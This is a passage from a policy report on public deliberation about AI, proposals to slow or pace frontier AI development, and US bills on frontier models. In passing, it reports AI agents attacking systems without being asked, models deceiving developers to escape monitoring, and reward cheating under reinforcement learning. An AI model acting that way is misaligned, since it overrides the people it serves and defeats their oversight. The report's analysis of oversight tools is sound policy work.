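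One solution is to follow an assembly with a referendum, as Ireland did. In 2017, 64% of the members of its Citizens' Assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A year later the government held a referendum, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly's 99 randomly chosen members had worked through the arguments, and the referendum gave the result a force that they could not have given it alone. Political parties offer another solution. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a Japanese party, founded in 2025, that turns ideas into official proposals when enough citizens support them. The party won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026, though many of its bills are small and uncontroversial.

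Neither solution exists at the global level. Landemore compares a global constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. The UN adopted the Declaration in 1948, and the first general treaties to turn it into binding law took effect in 1976. Waiting 28 years would defeat the purpose of an assembly on the pace of AI. Landemore adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint research or chips. That might persuade a small country, but American companies design most of the chips, so it would put little pressure on the United States.

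The sponsor also has power because it chooses the question. Even the Cambridge review board, which the city trusted with a real decision, could consider only public health. A company might ask the public how polite its chatbot should be, but not whether to build the next model. Chwalisz would rather see public authorities hold assemblies, especially local ones that can test an idea and adapt it. Some now hold them on AI. Tech Policy Press mentions new panels in Snohomish, Washington, and in Utah. Assembly members could also have the right to add questions to the agenda.

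Landemore's plan relies on the companies at first, because only they are in regular contact with a billion people. She admits that this would limit its legitimacy. In its defence, she argues that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected those constitutions without throwing them away. But the corrections often took more than a century, and the people who had been excluded had to fight for them.

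### AI mediators that steer the result

When thousands of people deliberate, someone has to summarise what they said, which gives the summariser power that is easy to overlook. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 warn about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An automatic summary might put these under a vague heading such as "community impact". It would represent 98% of the comments accurately but leave out the warnings that planners most needed to read. He also warns that such tools make people sound more united than they are.

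The models' answers may also favour particular values. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and some were more secular or more individualistic than any society in the survey. If such a model drafted a constitution for the world, people in many countries might not recognise their own views in it. The experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that people might not notice the model's influence.

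One practical remedy is for organisers to show participants how the system classified their comments and let them object. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves minority views as well as human summarisers do, and would bar tools that fail from public use. Landemore suggests using several models, which would leave a record of their disagreements for people to examine, though a few companies would still control all the models. Election officials have international norms for monitoring voting technology, but Weinberg notes that nothing similar exists for AI in public deliberation.

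In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise the idea of going further and replacing participants with simulations of them. Simulations would be faster and cheaper, which may tempt some organisers, but they can at best predict what people would say. They cannot give people the experience of changing their minds, or any reason to accept a decision that goes against them.

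### Publics that organise themselves

Some political scientists think citizens' assemblies are based on a mistaken view of politics. They argue that most people form their views as members of families, unions, churches and parties, whose interests conflict. These groups have a reason to compromise and accept defeat because they will deal with each other again on the next issue. An assembly's members are strangers who meet for a few weekends and then go home, so no group remains that is strong enough to make a government listen.

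David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how public deliberation can work. American doctors, patients and donors' families argued about a formula that would decide who received a donated kidney. Some wanted to save as many years of life as possible, while others thought this was unfair to older patients. After about ten years of meetings and several dropped proposals, they reached a compromise that most of them could accept.

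Defenders of assemblies can reply that organised groups also leave people out. Teenagers who confide in chatbots have no union, but a lottery can at least seat a few of their parents, or some older teenagers, alongside the experts. The two approaches are also compatible, since the Irish assembly was useful largely because parties and campaigners took up its recommendations and fought a referendum over them.

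Opponents of data centres are the closest thing the United States has so far to an organised public formed in response to AI. They came together over a problem they could see from their houses, and they won almost everywhere they got a vote. If Amodei is right about their motives, they may turn next to jobs, which towns cannot protect through zoning.

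## Calls to slow AI development, from the 2023 pause letter to pacing

Towns can turn away a data centre, but only AI companies, or governments with power over them, can slow model development. Researchers and campaigners have called for a slowdown since 2023, and the heads of several AI companies began doing so in 2026. The early appeals set a goal without explaining how anyone would enforce it. The newer proposals are generally more modest, but more specific about who must do what.

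### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that companies use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts, and that governments impose a moratorium if companies refused to stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

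No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter was easy to ignore because it gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4, so a rival could not have known whether its next model exceeded that limit. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause but named nobody to do it, so a company that stopped would have had to trust its competitors to stop too. The gene-splicing pause of 1974, by contrast, named specific experiments and was backed by a public funder with leverage over researchers.

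In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is reasonable for safety research but weaker for public deliberation. Legislators did not need a dangerous model to discuss AI in hiring or companion chatbots for children, and in the EU they were trying to write rules for general-purpose models at the time.

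### The superintelligence statement of 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another, much shorter appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it. Signatories ranged from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

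Replacing a fixed period with conditions avoids the question of what anyone could achieve in six months. It also gives the public a veto, unlike the later company proposals. But the statement did not say who would judge whether the conditions were met, or how a developer could tell in advance that a training run would produce superintelligence. It could influence opinion and legislation, and some members of Congress have since proposed a ban, but it gave companies no specific requirements.

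### Asking for the means to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to pause. The letter had 1,134 signatories, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

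The letter does not slow AI development by itself, but it addresses what was missing in 2023. An agreement to slow down needs ways to measure capability and to check what competitors are training, and both could take years to develop. People who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree to build these tools as a precaution.

### From testing releases to watching development

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models rather as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Before releasing a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a company would have to let a qualified outside body test it for four dangers:

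- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could block or reverse a release if the tests found an unacceptable risk. Amodei would limit this power to the four listed dangers so that officials could not use it to favour friends or punish critics. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

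The time gained would depend on how long the tests took and whether the model passed. The comparison with aircraft is also weak, because an aeroplane endangers few people while it sits in a hangar, but a company can use an unreleased model immediately, including to build its successor. This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, which can then do the same.

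By September, Amodei thought this process was speeding up progress across the industry. That summer, AI agents from several companies had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, to be taken not strictly in order: AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

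Embedded evaluators would have employee-like access to a company. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, which testing the finished models cannot reveal. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and agreed in October to let METR assess the company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up only a month later.

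Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Such access is not always enough. Supervisors had identified some of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it collapsed in 2023, but they had not made the bank fix them in time. Evaluators can publicly report that an AI company is breaking its promises, but someone else must have the power to stop it.

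### The five principles of November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would supply some of that power and apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes how each of the five principles would work.

| Principle | When it applies | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | When a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | The company assesses the risks and discloses serious incidents |
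| Testing and auditing | During development and before release | Government or licensed testers examine the model, and the authorities can block its release or further internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | All the time | Outside experts work inside the company |
| Speed limit | When a company finishes a significantly more capable model | The company waits before using that model to improve the next one |
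| Pacing the frontier | When a model reaches a set level of capability | The authorities can block training or use unless safety and security have improved to match |

Unlike the June plan, this one covers what happens inside a company before release. Its most specific part is the speed limit, for which Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. He compares it to a control rod slowing the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

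Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research to make future models more capable. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

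In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much time such waits would gain.

| Wait after each new model | Delay before superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The waits add up over successive AI models, but each one delays research by less than its full length because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, waiting 90 days after every model would gain about six months, and gaining a full year would require waiting about six months after each one. Amodei hopes that pacing will gain "an extra year or two". His speed limit would not achieve that alone, at least by this calculation, so most of the extra time would have to come from the fifth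 principle, for which he has set no thresholds.

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and he wants the driver to stop. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to about 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. The comparison works if the danger lies at a fixed level of capability and nobody can see it coming. Amodei believes people can learn to see the danger, because studying current models teaches researchers a great deal about how training goes wrong. If he is right, even a modest delay has some value, though 14 days can't contribute much.

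### OpenAI's limits on capability

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay came out, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

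To set such limits, companies need a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one fragment at a time, each about the length of a short word, and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. If the fragments that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ, then

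loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ... + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the next three fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. Its average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. That small change covers most of the progress people have noticed since 2022, so a limit would have to be very precise.

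Perplexity has an advantage over the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act because it usually reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of computing power misses.

The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well and can make it much more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, they could have made nearly all the progress of the next three years without breaking the agreement.

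Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same objection on 4 December with his own figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warned that if companies limit only pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get a high score by cheating, so a badly chosen limit could push developers towards the models that are hardest to trust.

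Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company tests on its own code and splits text differently. A model that splits the same program into half as many fragments has to predict twice as much text per fragment, so its loss could be twice as high even if it is equally capable. Embedded evaluators might solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character. They could also test finished models on difficult tasks, which would cover the later training that perplexity misses.

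Altman and Brockman tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, but as Constantin notes, they do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The plan has many of the same gaps as the 2023 letter, although it does begin with a measurement. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind.

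### Why each company waits for the others

A company that is cautious alone is at a disadvantage. This is a coordination problem, and a simple game shows what would solve it. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pace or race, and each rates the outcomes with a score that combines profit and safety. The scores used here are invented.

| | The other company paces | The other company races |
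|---|---|---|
| This company paces | 4 | 0 |
| This company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both pace. But a company that paces alone loses its customers and still faces the dangers its rival creates, so it gets 0. Let *p* be the probability, in one company's judgement, that the other will pace. The company can then expect:

from pacing: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

from racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

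Pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be more than two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Two companies that both want to pace may still race because neither trusts the other enough.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner would dominate a huge market. The expected value of racing is then 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* expected from pacing for any probability *p*. Even a company that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pacing.

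Whether a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma fits better depends on what company leaders believe. If they think a race could end with everyone losing control of AI, winning is worth little to them and they are in a stag hunt. This is probably the better description of what most of them say publicly. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Musk, supported Amodei's September call within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on, did not. But it is easy to support a slowdown in public, and a leader who thinks the danger is small or who faces impatient investors may privately see a prisoner's dilemma. One important company that sees it that way would be enough to undermine a voluntary agreement.

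Verification helps most in the stag hunt, because evaluators who confirm that a rival is pacing raise *p*. The requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of companies grows. If a company needs all four of its rivals to pace and judges each 90% likely to do so independently, the chance that all four pace is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below two-thirds.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that knows its rival is pacing still gains more by racing, so an agreement also needs a penalty for racing. A penalty of 2 would cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3 and turn the game into a stag hunt. If inspectors caught only half of violators, the expected penalty would be 1, and a company would gain as much by cheating as by keeping the agreement. Fast detection also reduces the temptation to cheat, because rivals can resume racing before the cheat gets far ahead.

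A company can change the game a little by pacing first. If pacing alone were worth 1 instead of 0, pacing would be the better choice at any *p* above one-half. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay, and The Straits Times put the rise at about 8% in early trading. One day's share price does not show whether customers will stay, but it gives rival executives some reason to think their companies can afford a short delay.

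### China

An agreement among American companies might let Chinese developers overtake them. Amodei thinks the United States is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would gain about four months, which would fit within that lead. The extra year or two Amodei hopes for would use up the lead unless China also slowed down.

His answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips more tightly while seeking safety agreements with its government. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In September the US and Chinese governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Altman urged the UN Security Council to adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

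The two halves of this strategy conflict. The Decoder describes Amodei's June essay as Cold War logic, with democracies using supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to slow China first and negotiate afterwards, which would lower the trust that a stag hunt requires. Defenders of the strategy can answer that China has more reason to negotiate while it is behind. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while competing in almost everything else, but they could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Nobody can yet verify an AI training run as easily.

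### Delayed benefits

Delaying AI could also lead to preventable deaths. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, a four-month delay would lead to about two million more deaths, provided it held up every medical advance by the full four months.

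That condition is unlikely to hold. Amodei's speed limit would not stop medical researchers from using existing models, and a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval process. In his June essay, Amodei wanted regulators to prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and computer-generated comparison groups in some trials. If such reforms safely saved a year, that would be three times the time lost to a four-month delay. Kapoor and colleagues want similar reforms. But these do not help a patient for whom a few months matter, and the case for delay still depends on how large the danger is, which nobody can measure well.

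### Self-interest and regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, often by making them too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. Anthropic's timing has also made people suspicious. In June, Scientific American reported that the company had called for a pause only days after filing confidentially to sell its shares to the public. A company can also promote its product to investors by warning that it may be dangerously powerful.

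In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he wants regulation. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down, and he objects to letting the AI industry police itself.

Several details of the November plan count against the charge of capture. It exempts companies far from the frontier. The speed limit applies to models significantly better than existing ones, so it would hold back the leader more than a rival that was catching up. Amodei also wants states to keep the power to pass stricter laws, and he would not let compliance with federal rules shield companies from liability for harm. A company seeking protection from competitors would more likely ask for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits. The capability thresholds are easier to abuse, because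 whoever sets them decides which company must stop and when.

None of this fully answers Karpf, because a plan can be sincere and well designed and still come from people nobody elected. The companies wrote the first drafts, chose the measures and decided which dangers to count, much as the scientists at Asilomar did. Legislators can correct this by consulting others before they settle the details and by giving a public body the power to set thresholds.

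### The antitrust suit

Competition law is a more practical obstacle. On 18 September 2026, paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounts to an unlawful agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

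American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove such an agreement, so the subscribers will need further evidence that the companies made one. But an actual agreement to delay better products could be open to legal challenge even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept harm from competition as a defence.

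Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They had good reason to be cautious, since companies could use a safety exemption to agree on prices or divide up customers.

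A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every frontier company to wait 60 days, the companies would not need to agree among themselves, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for legislation. This is a reason to prefer legislation to a private deal. Legislation would also give the public more of a say, though it would take longer.

### Who would use the extra time

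Amodei gives public deliberation as one reason for pacing. He writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for the necessary debate would be good. Anthropic's steps so far are aimed at safety and security instead. According to Parekh, the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to that work, on top of dozens who had already moved. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The delay to its next model will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security, regardless of public opinion.

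Others who discuss pacing also tend to think first of technical uses for the extra time. Noahpinion, an economics blog, mentions better security at biology laboratories and better alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but does not suggest how to decide. Landemore and Tang's global assembly is one of the few proposals that would give the public a formal role in pacing.

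Safety teams can use short delays because they already exist and know what to work on. A national citizens' assembly would need 9 to 15 months, far longer than a 14-day wait or even the four months that a 60-day wait might gain. A lasting slowdown would help an assembly more. If pacing stretched the doubling time of AI capability from four months to eight, capability would grow less than fourfold during a 15-month assembly, compared with about 13-fold at the recent pace. The models that members heard evidence about could then still resemble those in use when the assembly reported.

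Even a lasting slowdown at the frontier would do little about models that people already use. Companion chatbots, writing assistants and targeting software could keep spreading while companies held back their next models, and teenagers could grow attached to chatbots even if superintelligence were delayed. Legislators would still have to pass rules for these products, though slower progress would give them a more stable set of products to regulate.

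## Bills in the United States Congress to slow or stop frontier AI

A company can abandon a promise to wait, and its competitors don't have to make one, but a law could bind them all. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous frontier model and one that would ban superintelligence. None has passed. Congress had already spent more than a year arguing about whether states could regulate AI companies at all.

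### Who may legislate

American states can regulate AI unless a federal law overrides theirs, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most of their AI laws. Senate rules limit what a budget bill may contain, so a Senate committee made the moratorium a condition on federal money. States would have had to comply to get certain broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Congress had no rules of its own to replace the state laws, so the moratorium would mostly have left AI unregulated.

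At the end of 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to target state AI laws, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court. State legislators still introduced more AI bills than ever.

Later attempts at pre-emption offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors said it would "federalize" the leading state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).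 Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft did not fully match those laws, since its definition of a serious incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought the pre-emption made it "net-negative as written".

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would have pre-empted only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. In September, Senate negotiators still wanted to override state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford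 2026), which compared the three main regulatory bills on 4 December, found that none would pre-empt stronger state laws. Over 18 months, the main proposals had gone from ten years of pre-emption to three years, and then to almost none.

### What the states have done

Three states have laws specifically on frontier AI:

- California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety practices and report severe incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and allows civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025).
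- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety plans, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- Illinois's SB 315 is the newest of the three, and Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have absorbed it along with the other two.

States reached this approach after a stronger one failed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. State legislators then put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Publishing a safety plan may embarrass a company into following it, but SB 53 does not let California stop a model.

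Some states are now seeking stronger powers. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Experts commissioned by Governor Newsom have proposed letting California order a dangerous model shut down.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September, the five legislators behind the three state laws asked the frontier companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The sponsors said this should not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Lawmakers rarely ask an industry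 to restrain itself because the law is too slow. Such an agreement between competitors could also bring an antitrust suit, and a state legislature cannot exempt the companies from federal competition law.

### Four federal proposals

Three of the four federal proposals have a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee tests of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The fourth, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would start with a ban.

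| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) |
| What triggers it | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations (July version) | Releasing an advanced model | Using a frontier model inside the company or releasing it | Developing advanced AI |
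| Who checks the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | A new cabinet-level agency |
| What the government can stop | Dangerous models | Any release it has not approved | Models that fail federal standards or pose an immediate danger | All superintelligence, and other advanced development during a pause |
| Limit on growth in capability | None | None | The regulator can require one | A permanent ceiling below superintelligence |

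Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills. The July version set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A year-long violation would therefore cost at most $365 million. Anthropic went public at a valuation about 4,000 times that amount, so an order to suspend a model would worry a leading developer far more than the fine. Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking.

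Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government has to act to stop a release. Licensing slows every company, including careful ones, by however long the regulator takes. Like Amodei's June proposal, the MONITOR Act would let a company use an unapproved model internally.

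The SAFE AI Act covers that internal use. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them widely or sold them. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers for a "serious and immediate danger". Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties, which would give them a financial reason to be careful even where the regulator had set no rule.

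It is also the first of these bills to address pacing directly. The regulator could make a company set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs used to build its models, such as computing power. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the regulator forbid fully automated AI research.

A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it wouldn't count gains from better methods. Suppose the regulator lets a company double its training computation each year, and better methods also double what the company gets from each operation. The company's effective computation then grows fourfold in a year and 16-fold in two. A limit on capability itself would avoid this problem, but the companies' argument over perplexity shows that they are far from agreeing on a measure.

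A bill from Sanders and Casar goes much further. According to its summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), it would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency had clear rules and a way to review models. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that did so (the "corporate death penalty"). The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban. In March, Sanders had introduced a separate moratorium on new data centres.

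Narrower bills would provide some of the tools a slowdown needs. One from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Another would have the government's testing centre track to what extent AI systems are developing their own successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents that bill as a response to the AI employees' July letter.

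### A model released today

If a large Californian company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it on 5 December 2026, the state's SB 53 requires the company to publish information about its safety practices. No federal statute requires anyone to test the model before release.

Suppose the president signs one of the four bills on 1 March 2027, and the company plans to release a better model that June.

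| If this bill became law | The model already on sale | The model planned for June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | The company must disclose risks, report incidents and admit auditors once those duties begin | The same duties, but no need for permission |
| MONITOR | Stays on sale, unless the law also covers earlier releases | Needs approval if licensing has begun by June |
| SAFE AI | The Commerce Secretary can halt it in an emergency almost immediately | No compulsory government test, because most of the rules start in September 2028 |
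| Ban Artificial Superintelligence | Illegal if it meets the bill's definition of superintelligence | Development stops until the new agency has rules |

The strongest regulatory bill would thus do little about the June model unless that model caused an emergency. The ban would take effect soonest, but nobody could predict how long it would last. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the agency's main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. If an AI agency took as long, the ban would last three and a half years, many times longer than any pause the companies have offered. A president who disliked the ban could end it early by having the agency adopt weak rules.

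### Definitions that catch too much or too little

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. This threshold is much lower than the one in the 2025 superintelligence statement. Current models already write software, translate and prove theorems as well as skilled people, so a prosecutor could argue that they qualify. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, published by Reason in November 2026, makes this objection in its title.

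Supporters who argue that some existing models are dangerous enough to ban would have to defend taking away products that hundreds of millions of people use, since the bill provides for destroying superintelligent systems. If they want to ban only future systems, they could define these by named tests. A clear definition matters more in this bill than in the others because the penalty is prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

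Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The ban would target an activity, which inspectors can observe, instead of a level of intelligence. It would still need to specify what counts as recursive self-improvement, because engineers already use AI to write code for new models. One option is to use the level of human oversight that the SAFE AI Act requires.

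A computing threshold is easy to apply, but better methods let capable models fall below it, as they do with the EU's threshold, which is a tenth as high. The July FRONTIER Act at least counted substantial modifications after the original training, which would cover much of the reinforcement learning that a limit on perplexity would miss.

### Eighteen months

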